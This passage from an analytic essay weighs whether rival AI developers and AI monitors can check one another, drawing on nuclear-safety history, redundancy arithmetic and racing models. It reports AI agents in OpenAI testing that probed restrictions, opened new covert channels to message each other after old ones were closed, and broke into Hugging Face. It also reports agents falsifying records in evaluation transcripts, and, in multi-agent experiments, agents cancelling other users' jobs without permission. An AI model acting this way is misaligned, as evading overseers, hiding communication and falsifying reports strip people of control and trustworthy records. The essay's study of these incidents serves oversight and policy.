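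Unlike warheads, agents can find ways around a repair. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so it can teach a model to look for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI found that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. That model had also been trained while an earlier message board and route to the internet were open. After OpenAI closed them, agents running the model found a new way to leave each other messages, so the early incidents had prepared the agents for the later one at least as well as they had prepared the company.

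Agents also make many attempts. Forlini reports that the AI took about 17,600 actions during the Hugging Face attack, most of which failed. If each action had an independent one in 10,000 chance of opening a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 83 percent. A weakness that a human crew might never find can therefore become a likely cause of an accident.

All the incidents so far have been survivable, but the reason is less clear. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, noticed that the agent ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. These agents were pursuing a better test score, and destruction would have done little to help. OpenAI could argue that its training had made them careful, but no safeguard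 in the test environment would have stopped agents with a more harmful aim from using the same access. The mild outcome owed a good deal to luck, by the test applied earlier to the 1962 Vandenberg launch.

In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. This is a guess, but it matters because small accidents teach an organization to avoid large ones only if they come first and have similar causes. Companies also know only about the incidents that left traces. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but it could not rule out having missed some.

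### Who controls the record

AI companies decide much of what outsiders can learn about their accidents, as the Air Force did when it withheld the investigation of the stray U-2. METR's researchers took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which invited them back twice when they needed more data. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, which left out the May warnings and the agents' later access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's handling of the warnings was also outside their remit, although Sagan would have started there. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

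LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the researchers but objected to the terms of the investigation. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could refuse to admit investigators the next time. METR's researchers wrote that they had considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

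California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has been open about the attack, and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A court could force OpenAI to disclose facts it would rather keep private. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's own safety disclosures against it, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to write less down. Sagan found the same reaction in crews who expected blame for an accident.

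One LessWrong commenter wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after American plane crashes, or else a law requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents. Such a law would suit AI companies better than it would have suited the Strategic Air Command, which could plausibly say that it had to keep its procedures secret from the enemy. Companies have trade secrets and some real security concerns, but they can explain who received a warning and why the test continued without revealing how to build a model.

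## Whether AI developers and systems can monitor each other

METR's researchers came to OpenAI by invitation, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Naam and Brin hope for a faster check, in which competing companies and AI systems watch each other. This relies on redundancy, the engineering practice of providing several ways to do a job so that it still gets done unless all of them fail.

In theory, redundancy sharply reduces the chance of failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car whose brake circuit fails one time in ten. With a second, independent circuit, the brakes fail one time in a hundred, and with a third, one time in a thousand. By the same reasoning, if three AI monitors each missed one fault in ten, independently of one another, all three would miss the same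 fault only one time in a thousand.

### How extra guards can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. An extra guard might cause a failure that disables all the others, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt well protected might take more risks.

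Bendor's arithmetic works only if the circuits fail independently. Suppose instead that each of n monitors misses a fault with probability p, and that a share b of those misses has a common cause that affects every monitor. The chance that all of them miss the fault is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ.

If each of three monitors has a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.001 when no failures have a common cause, but about 0.02 when a fifth of them do. Adding monitors reduces only the chance that they all fail independently, so even a hundred monitors would leave the total at about 0.02. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) estimates that about a tenth of failures typically have a common cause. He recommends using components from different manufacturers with different technologies, because identical units beyond the first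 two or three usually add little.

An extra component can also be dangerous itself. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines, as a fire might. Suppose each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, far higher than for any real engine. An aircraft with one engine then has a 10 percent chance of crashing, one with two engines about 8 percent, and one with three about 12 percent. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

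Guards are themselves a security risk because any of them might help attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. A company that let a competitor's AI inspect its systems would take a similar risk by giving one more outsider a way in.

Shirking is different because it requires the monitors to know about each other. A guard may relax if a colleague is also on duty, but a spare brake circuit works the same whether or not there is another one. If having colleagues raises each monitor's chance of missing a fault from 0.1 to 0.5, three monitors will all miss it with probability 0.125, which is worse than the 0.1 for one diligent monitor. The table gives the chance that every monitor misses a fault, assuming that a monitor working alone stays diligent.

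| Monitors | Diligent and independent | A fifth of misses have a common cause | Independent, but each misses half when in company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The case against adding monitors depends on how badly they shirk, because four monitors who shirk can together do better than one diligent monitor. Bunn (2004) made this objection to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In that model, guards are at most 84 percent effective together, and six guards are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces every guard's remaining effectiveness by 15 percent, which makes five guards about 92 percent effective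 together.

Bunn also gave reasons why a larger guard force might be more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them the confidence to fight. It could also assign two people to every critical task, so that no single traitor could cause a catastrophe. Bunn concluded that theory alone could not settle the question, and he proposed collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers test real guards.

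Sagan's example of excessive risk-taking is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A joint in one of its boosters had two rubber seals. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first from closing properly, and four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold disabled both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to launch to rules that demanded more evidence than the engineers had, so the case does not clearly prove Sagan's point. Still, extra risk-taking can cancel the benefit of a safeguard. If better monitoring cuts the chance of missing a fault from 10 percent to 2 percent, and a developer responds by running five times as many risky experiments, it will miss as many faults as before.

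*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three problems in a guard force. Common-cause failures were enough to make adding guards backfire, and shirking made the effect worse. Risk-taking alone did not make extra guards backfire, but it left the system more exposed to a common-cause failure. Because the simulation is built mostly from Sagan's own hypotheses, it can show how these effects interact but not how strong they are in real life.

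### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Recent studies give some idea of how large b is for AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The models were wrong about a third of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51. In the formula above, that gives a b of about 0.16.

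Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For the nine models r was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. The whole panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

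Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer. The two most similar models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were more independent than the models, with ten human annotators equivalent to about six independent votes on these sentences by the same measure.

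Ambiguous sentences don't seem to fully explain why the models agreed on mistakes. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of the people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. However, classifying sentences is very different from noticing that an AI agent has broken into a server, and Kohli acknowledges that the correlation might differ in more open-ended work.

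Forecasting is a little closer to the judgments a monitor has to make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had an average correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

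Most of these models are old as of late 2026, but newer ones may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. The balance-of-power argument depends on having several developers close to the frontier, so that none can dominate, but their models may be the most likely to miss the same things.

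Some kinds of variety help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly downloadable models, acting as judges of other models' answers, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. Kohli calculates that cutting the correlation among the original nine models from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their worth from 2.2 votes to 3.5. These results give some support to Drexler's advice to train AI systems differently, although just buying them from different companies may not be enough.

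The best evidence in favor of redundancy comes from software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-interception program, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs, using models from several developers and three programming languages, and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that enclosed them.

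Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and his colleagues took the majority vote of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting was especially effective at correcting the rare programs that were very unreliable. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on only 419, probably because the other programs in a group could outvote one that was wrong in its own way. But those 419 failures remained in many groups whose programs shared the same mistake. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that redundancy will greatly reduce failures, but not below the level set by the common cause.

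A company using several AI monitors could investigate whenever any one of them raised an alarm, which would catch more faults than waiting for a majority. But if each monitor had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a harmless project, and these chances were independent, nine monitors would raise at least one false alarm on 37 percent of harmless projects. A company might tolerate that rate if an alarm meant pausing a test for half an hour, but a government could not if it were deciding whether to sabotage a rival.

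### Groups of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can supply the kind of data Bunn wanted from mock attacks, and researchers can repeat the experiments dozens of times. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers tested five Anthropic models.

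In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's, which means about 16 more missed cases in a test with 28 sepsis patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

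Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which is close to what Sagan called shirking. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it removed 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. A Claude model identified these behaviors from the agents' records, so the analysis relies on a model's judgments of closely related models.

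Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements at the start.

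In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same combination worked best. But Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. So an organization cannot assume that a team is safe because its members are, or predict a team's safety on one task from its record on another.

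These agents were teammates, and rivals might watch each other more closely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied an intermediate case, in which each agent worked for a different user but all drew on the same limited resource. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba in 77 scenarios. For comparison, it also included a setup in which one agent, called a coordinator, served all the users.

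In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each asked an agent to get their computing jobs done overnight, but the computing budget was too small for all the jobs. The agents could message each other. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12 percent and the coordinator 32 percent.

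Larger teams had more passive members. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of active agents rose from about 3.3 to 4. The larger teams also had different workloads, which may account for part of the change.

Other agents intervened too much. The OpenAI and Alibaba models often canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did so. Groups usually scored higher in runs with such interference, but the users whose agents lost out would probably not consider it a well-functioning system of checks.

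In another setting, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. When each patient's information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient. In 80 percent of those failures, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57 percent the agent handling the booking already had them when it took its last action. Brin's proposal requires AIs to notice misconduct and then act on it, and these agents often failed to act on what they knew.

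Teams with a lead agent got better results for their computing budget at every team size, much as a safety lead helped in Srinivasan's experiments. A lead agent looks more like a regulator than a balance of power, because it has authority over the rest. But Paliskara and colleagues also tested a task in which four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline. A team of Opus 5 agents without a leader did about as well as one with a leader when all of its agents were told which changes mattered most. Rivals might similarly be able to follow a shared safety standard without anyone in charge, if they first agree on the standard.

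Neither experiment rewarded agents for exposing each other, which is the part of Brin's plan meant to prevent shirking. A competitor has more reason than a teammate to look for faults, since it may gain customers by finding them. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of reporting it had no such incentive. But rewards would not help with mistakes that every model makes, and they may be weakest where a fault is widespread, because a company has little to gain by publicizing a rival's problem if journalists will ask whether its own models have it too.

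### Companies that test each other's models

People at rival companies might be better monitors than rival models, because they bring their own tests and experience. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's publicly available models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company temporarily relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how its models behaved without them.

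PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the companies tested for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, although GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says the tests found flaws in both companies' products.

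This is evidence for Naam's view, and against the worry that companies would refuse such inspections. Both companies gave a direct competitor unusual access and let it publish criticism. Anthropic's verdict on o3 is also more believable because Anthropic had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Two companies that design their tests separately are less likely to overlook the same problem than one company testing twice.

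OpenAI and Anthropic are not fully independent, though. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause may disable them all. The two companies are different manufacturers, but they make similar products by similar methods. If both monitored models by reading their written reasoning, for instance, a model that had learned to leave its misconduct out of that reasoning could escape detection by both.

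The exercise also covered only models that customers could already use. To catch something like the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an internal model, a rival would need access to unfinished models and the systems they run on. That access would have to be continuous, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of resuming the test.

Even then, someone would have to act on what the rival found. A competitor that had seen the agents' message board in June could have complained, or gone public and hoped customers would object, but it could not have stopped the test.

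## What competition does to safety effort

A company that cannot stop a rival from running a dangerous test may still affect how carefully the rival works. Competition might reward safety if customers leave careless developers for careful ones. It might also lead a careful developer to cut corners because it fears that a careless one will overtake it.

Formal work on the question began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first advanced AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's safety level alone determines the chance of disaster. The researchers found that more teams or greater hostility between them could increase the danger.

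### Why more firms may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its arrival but lowers the risk of "doom," an existential catastrophe. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing its own division while the others keep theirs. For each firm, the better odds of arriving first from putting slightly more into speed just balance the added risk of doom.

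Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that when more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. With the total fixed, the added danger comes from how firms use their resources.

The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it. Above it, the expected value of success is negative, but the firms race anyway. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Let AGI be worth 40 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and let doom cost every firm 100. If the chance of doom is d, success is worth

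40 × (1 − d) − 100 × d,

which is negative once d exceeds about 29 percent. If the chance of doom is 24 percent with three firms and 31 percent with four, then three is the most the industry can have before success becomes a bad bet. With four, the winner can expect to lose 3.4. But a firm that lets someone else win can expect to lose 31, so it would still rather be the winner. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

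Greater fear of doom does not necessarily deter firms from racing. If the loss from doom were 1,000 instead of 100, the winner in the four-firm example would expect to lose 282 and the others 310, so winning would still be better by about 28. Waltz's deterrence works because a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but a firm cannot avoid doom by staying out of the race while its rivals continue.

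*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this reasoning furthest. It describes a "suicide region," a set of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe makes the region larger. This result follows from the assumption that the second firm faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does, so it gains nothing by waiting. The assumption may be about right for a company in fifth place, but it is too strong for a leading developer, whose own speed adds to the danger.

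Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on doom depends on the critical number. Extra resources can leave room for more safety work when there are few firms, but make doom more likely when there are many. A government could therefore do harm by restricting computing power in a concentrated industry. A RAND model suggests that states' incentives will continue to favor accelerating AGI development.

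### A worked example with three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives equations for the pressure on labs to hurry. The race takes place during a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

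Let V be the amount by which the industry's total hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. (Hazard is the accumulated rate of catastrophe, and small amounts of it are close to probabilities.) With N labs, each accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that slows down alone removes only V/N. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount on future profits, and also some of its chance of winning commercial leadership. It accepts the delay only if

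V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying by N gives the smallest V that would persuade a racing lab to wait:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's main case has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A lab that delays a month loses 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds, or 2.75 percent in all. Since its delay removes only a third of V, the lab will wait only if V is at least three times that loss, about 8.3 percent. A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their odds unchanged and remove all of V, so a month's delay would be worthwhile once V exceeded 0.25 percent.

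| Arrangement | V needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate incentives and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ to produce that result. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. The racing labs still go too fast, but slowing them would gain much less.

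Gan then separates two reasons labs race. They want the prize for getting ahead, and each bears only part of the harm its speed does to the industry. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, and to 33 percent if labs still competed for the prize but counted all of that harm. The prize therefore explains 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if we remove it first, but 39 percent if we remove it second. The average is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent, so Gan's results support treating the prize as the main cause only when the starting risk is high.

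One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability spending from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful that a firm that convincingly commits to caution will lead others to slow down. In Gan's equations, small acts of restraint slow rivals only when the prize is large compared with what each lab would be worth without it; when the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

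### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a second competitor creates the danger but further competitors usually reduce it. A year later, his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors.

Polborn begins with the physicists of 1942, who worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but later decided he could accept odds of about three in a million. In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone. Only the loosest version matters for survival, so a player who is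 stricter than the rest gives up power without making anyone safer. All the players therefore choose equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends on the player who most wants to win. This supports Scott Alexander's fear that the most careless developer would set the pace.

Let v be the value of winning to that player, as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe, and let α measure how decisive a technical advantage is. Let ε be the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the players loosen restrictions by a further 1 percent. They can stop loosening only where

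ε ≥ α × ((N − 1)/N²) × v/(1 + v/N).

With v at 0.1 and α at 10, two players cannot stop until the next 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by about 0.24 percent. Ten players can stop when it would cut that chance by about 0.09 percent, because a small advantage shifts the odds much less against nine opponents than against one. But total recklessness is also always an equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

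However, the same condition implies that three players are more reckless than two if they value winning more than avoiding catastrophe (v > 1). This could easily describe companies, because bankruptcy limits what a company's owners can lose, no matter how much harm the company does.

Polborn's result also depends on where the danger comes from. The first atomic bomb would either have ignited the atmosphere or not, so a second bomb of the same size would have added no risk. But AI agents can escape from any developer's servers, so each additional developer adds risk. Gan tried a version of the model in which every lab contributes a fixed amount of hazard. Beyond three labs, each lab's desire to hurry could weaken, as in Polborn's model, but the total risk still rose with every lab added, up to the five he tested. Gan's version better describes accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

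### What rivals know, and when they wait

A balance of power needs rivals of roughly equal strength. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but "drastically reduce safety to win" when they learn they are close. The closeness that keeps any one state from dominating therefore also gives each state the strongest reason to neglect safety. They also find that public information about capabilities is generally less dangerous than private information, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that teams took more risks the more they knew about each other. Inspections that reveal a rival's progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be.

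Close rivals might also restrain each other through something like deterrence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between a full pause and an all-out race, while safety knowledge advances steadily. If their capabilities are equal and not too far ahead of safety knowledge, both can pause, because each expects that breaking away would start a race. That threat stops working once capabilities are too far ahead. Racing is also a possible equilibrium, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can go. Gan, who discusses this model, notes that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, a particular problem when companies keep their best AI models for internal use.

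Rivalry can even make firms too slow to release products. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. A release shows whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Since the firms use similar methods, each learns something about its own product by watching the other's. When private tests are poor, both may delay, each hoping the other will release first.

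As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the two firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally to holding back as they would if they were cooperating. Similar technology makes early release more likely, because similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is worth most when both are safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, there is no competitor to take customers from. The similarity between frontier models, which makes them poor monitors of one another, therefore also encourages early release. However, Choi and his colleagues assume that firms can withdraw a bad release, so their model fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes control.

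### Races between people and between language models

Researchers have also put people and AI models into a simplified race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player game given to language models, in which each company chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps and earns more points in that round. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end wins 100 points. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The probability of a setback rises with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

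Over nine rounds, two companies that always play safe get 59 points each. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6 points if it escapes the setback. Taking the chance of a setback into account, it averages about 109 points at the lowest risk and 12 at the highest. If its rival always plays unsafe, a company gets 5.4 points by playing safe and 6.8 by playing unsafe too, even at the highest risk. A company that expects its rival to play unsafe therefore has a reason to do the same.

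Domingos and Han ran the two-player game with people and found no clear difference in behavior between the 60 and 90 percent conditions. The players' later choices seemed to depend on the opponent's last move, who was ahead, and their own opening moves. Pham and colleagues tested seven language models and found no common strategy. Models that played unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk and to their opponents. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

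This is weak evidence about real developers. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected points, and relabeling the choices could change how they played. The setback also hurts only the company that took the risks, while in the economic models the danger falls on everyone.

### What developers do under pressure

Developers have allowed for the competitive pressure in these models when writing their safety frameworks. In a framework, a company commits to particular safeguards once its AI reaches particular capabilities. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic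 included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it.

That reasoning resembles the logic of the suicide region and has the same weakness, because a second dangerous system can fail in ways the first does not. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far standards can fall in one step, but it would not stop a gradual decline if the rival kept lowering its own. Sagan would also ask who decides that a competitor's system is dangerous enough to trigger the clause, since the people who know the most about the competition may be the ones with a product to launch.

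Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the objection that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival. Executives at other companies feel the same tension. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, only days before.

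Bueno de Mesquita thinks such statements can be sincere and still serve a company's interests. If a rule binds every firm, a firm no longer has to sacrifice safety to keep up. The models explain why the same people might call for restraint and keep racing. But a company that wanted only to look responsible, or to burden smaller competitors with rules, would make similar statements.

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before. Audits could still lead them to do more safety work. In Gan's model, when every lab raises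 the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs did not use some of the added safety to go faster, much as Sagan feared that managers with more guards would take more risks.

### When safety pays

Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top," in which companies copy each other's safety practices because customers and employees value them. There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May, though governments were also asking for such documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been willing to test each other's models, and Axios reports that OpenAI decided to pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack.

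Gan's model can't be used to estimate how much this matters, because it leaves out revenue from customers and fixes each lab's safety spending in advance, so a lab can't win business by being careful. It does show why easy switching between suppliers, which Naam emphasizes, could help. If customers readily switch to a better AI system that arrives later, a head start is worth less. Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. But Choi and his colleagues expect switching to become harder as AI agents learn their users' habits and companies build their work around the agents.

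After Congress deregulated American air fares and routes in 1978, competition between airlines intensified, but the accident rate continued to fall. Passengers hear about crashes and can choose another airline, so a careless airline loses customers. The government also kept setting safety standards, which no airline could relax to keep up with a competitor. AI customers can likewise notice when an agent deletes their files, and will pay for one that does not. They are much less able to notice a weakness in how a company contains its internal models, and most of the harm from such a weakness might fall on people who are not customers.

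Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. Choi and his colleagues calculate that a single firm's choices will match society's interests if the share of this harm it pays for equals the share of the total benefit it keeps as profit. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, since it would pay for all the harm from a release but receive only a quarter of the benefit. With two firms, the same rule would align their joint interests with society's, but each would still want to release first.

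In Gan's terms, the right liability rule could make a lab take into account more of the harm it causes, which by itself would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 33 percent at best. That reduction assumes the lab could pay for the damage. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order the payment. Liability works best in cases like California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns an attack that did limited damage and that the victim noticed within days.

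## The stability–instability paradox

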